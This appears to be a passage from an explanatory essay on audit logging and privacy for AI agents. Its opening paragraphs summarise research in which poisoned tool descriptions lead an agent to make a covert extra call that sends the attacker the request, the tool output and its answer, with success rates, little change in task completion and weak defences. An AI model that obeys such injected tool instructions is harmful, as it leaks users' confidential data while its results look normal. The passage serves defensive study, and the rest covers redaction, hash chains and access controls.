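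The agent then did the task it had been given and sent the attacker a copy of the request, the tool's response and its own answer. Across 18 combinations of models and tool servers, the agent made the extra call between 62.6% and 100% of the time. In 16 of them, its task completion rate changed by less than seven percentage points, so a user who looked only at the result would have had little reason to be suspicious.

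The attack still succeeded more than 55% of the time against three defences in a test with GPT-4o and GitHub's tools. A detector for hidden instructions wrongly flagged about 86% of harmless tool descriptions. Newer models than those tested may resist the attack better. Hu and colleagues recommend having the harness, the software around the agent, authorise any additional call. A deployer can also have the harness do all the logging, so that the agent never has a good reason to send records anywhere.

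### The privacy objection

A hospital or law firm may object that keeping logs lets strangers read confidential work, most of which has nothing to do with misuse. Security researchers similarly worry that strangers will read about flaws that haven't been patched. Base rates support these objections, since more than 98% of the sessions flagged for review in the example above involved no misuse.

Redaction helps when investigators don't need the details. A shop can replace a card number with the same code each time it appears, so reviewers can still notice repeated refunds. Masters and colleagues recommend recording what was left out and why, which keeps readers from mistaking a partial record for a complete one.

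The shop can also delete old details without breaking the hash chain. *aiAuthZ* calculates its hashes from a digest of each entry's content, so it can later erase the encrypted content and still verify the chain. The decision and its outcome remain on record. Someone could still recover a date of birth from the digest by trying every possible date until the hash matched. To prevent this, the shop can add a secret key to the digest calculation and destroy the key along with the content.

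Customers could also hold the data themselves. Anthropic plans a service called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, through which eligible organisations will store retained data in cloud systems they control. This reduces the damage from a breach at Anthropic. But a customer who is the attacker might delete the evidence, so the provider should at least keep the hashes and check for missing records.

Restricting review protects customers whose data the provider holds. Logging reviewers' access discourages casual snooping, but customers have to trust the company that keeps the log. Anthropic offers eligible organisations their own access logs and encryption keys they manage themselves, which gives them some means of checking.

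These measures work best when a company treats the parts of a record differently. The shop could keep the clerk's identity, the amount, the rule and the result for a year, and delete the text of customers' messages after 30 days unless investigators need it. The shop could still find the clerk with the weekly refunds, because the names, dates and amounts show the fraud.
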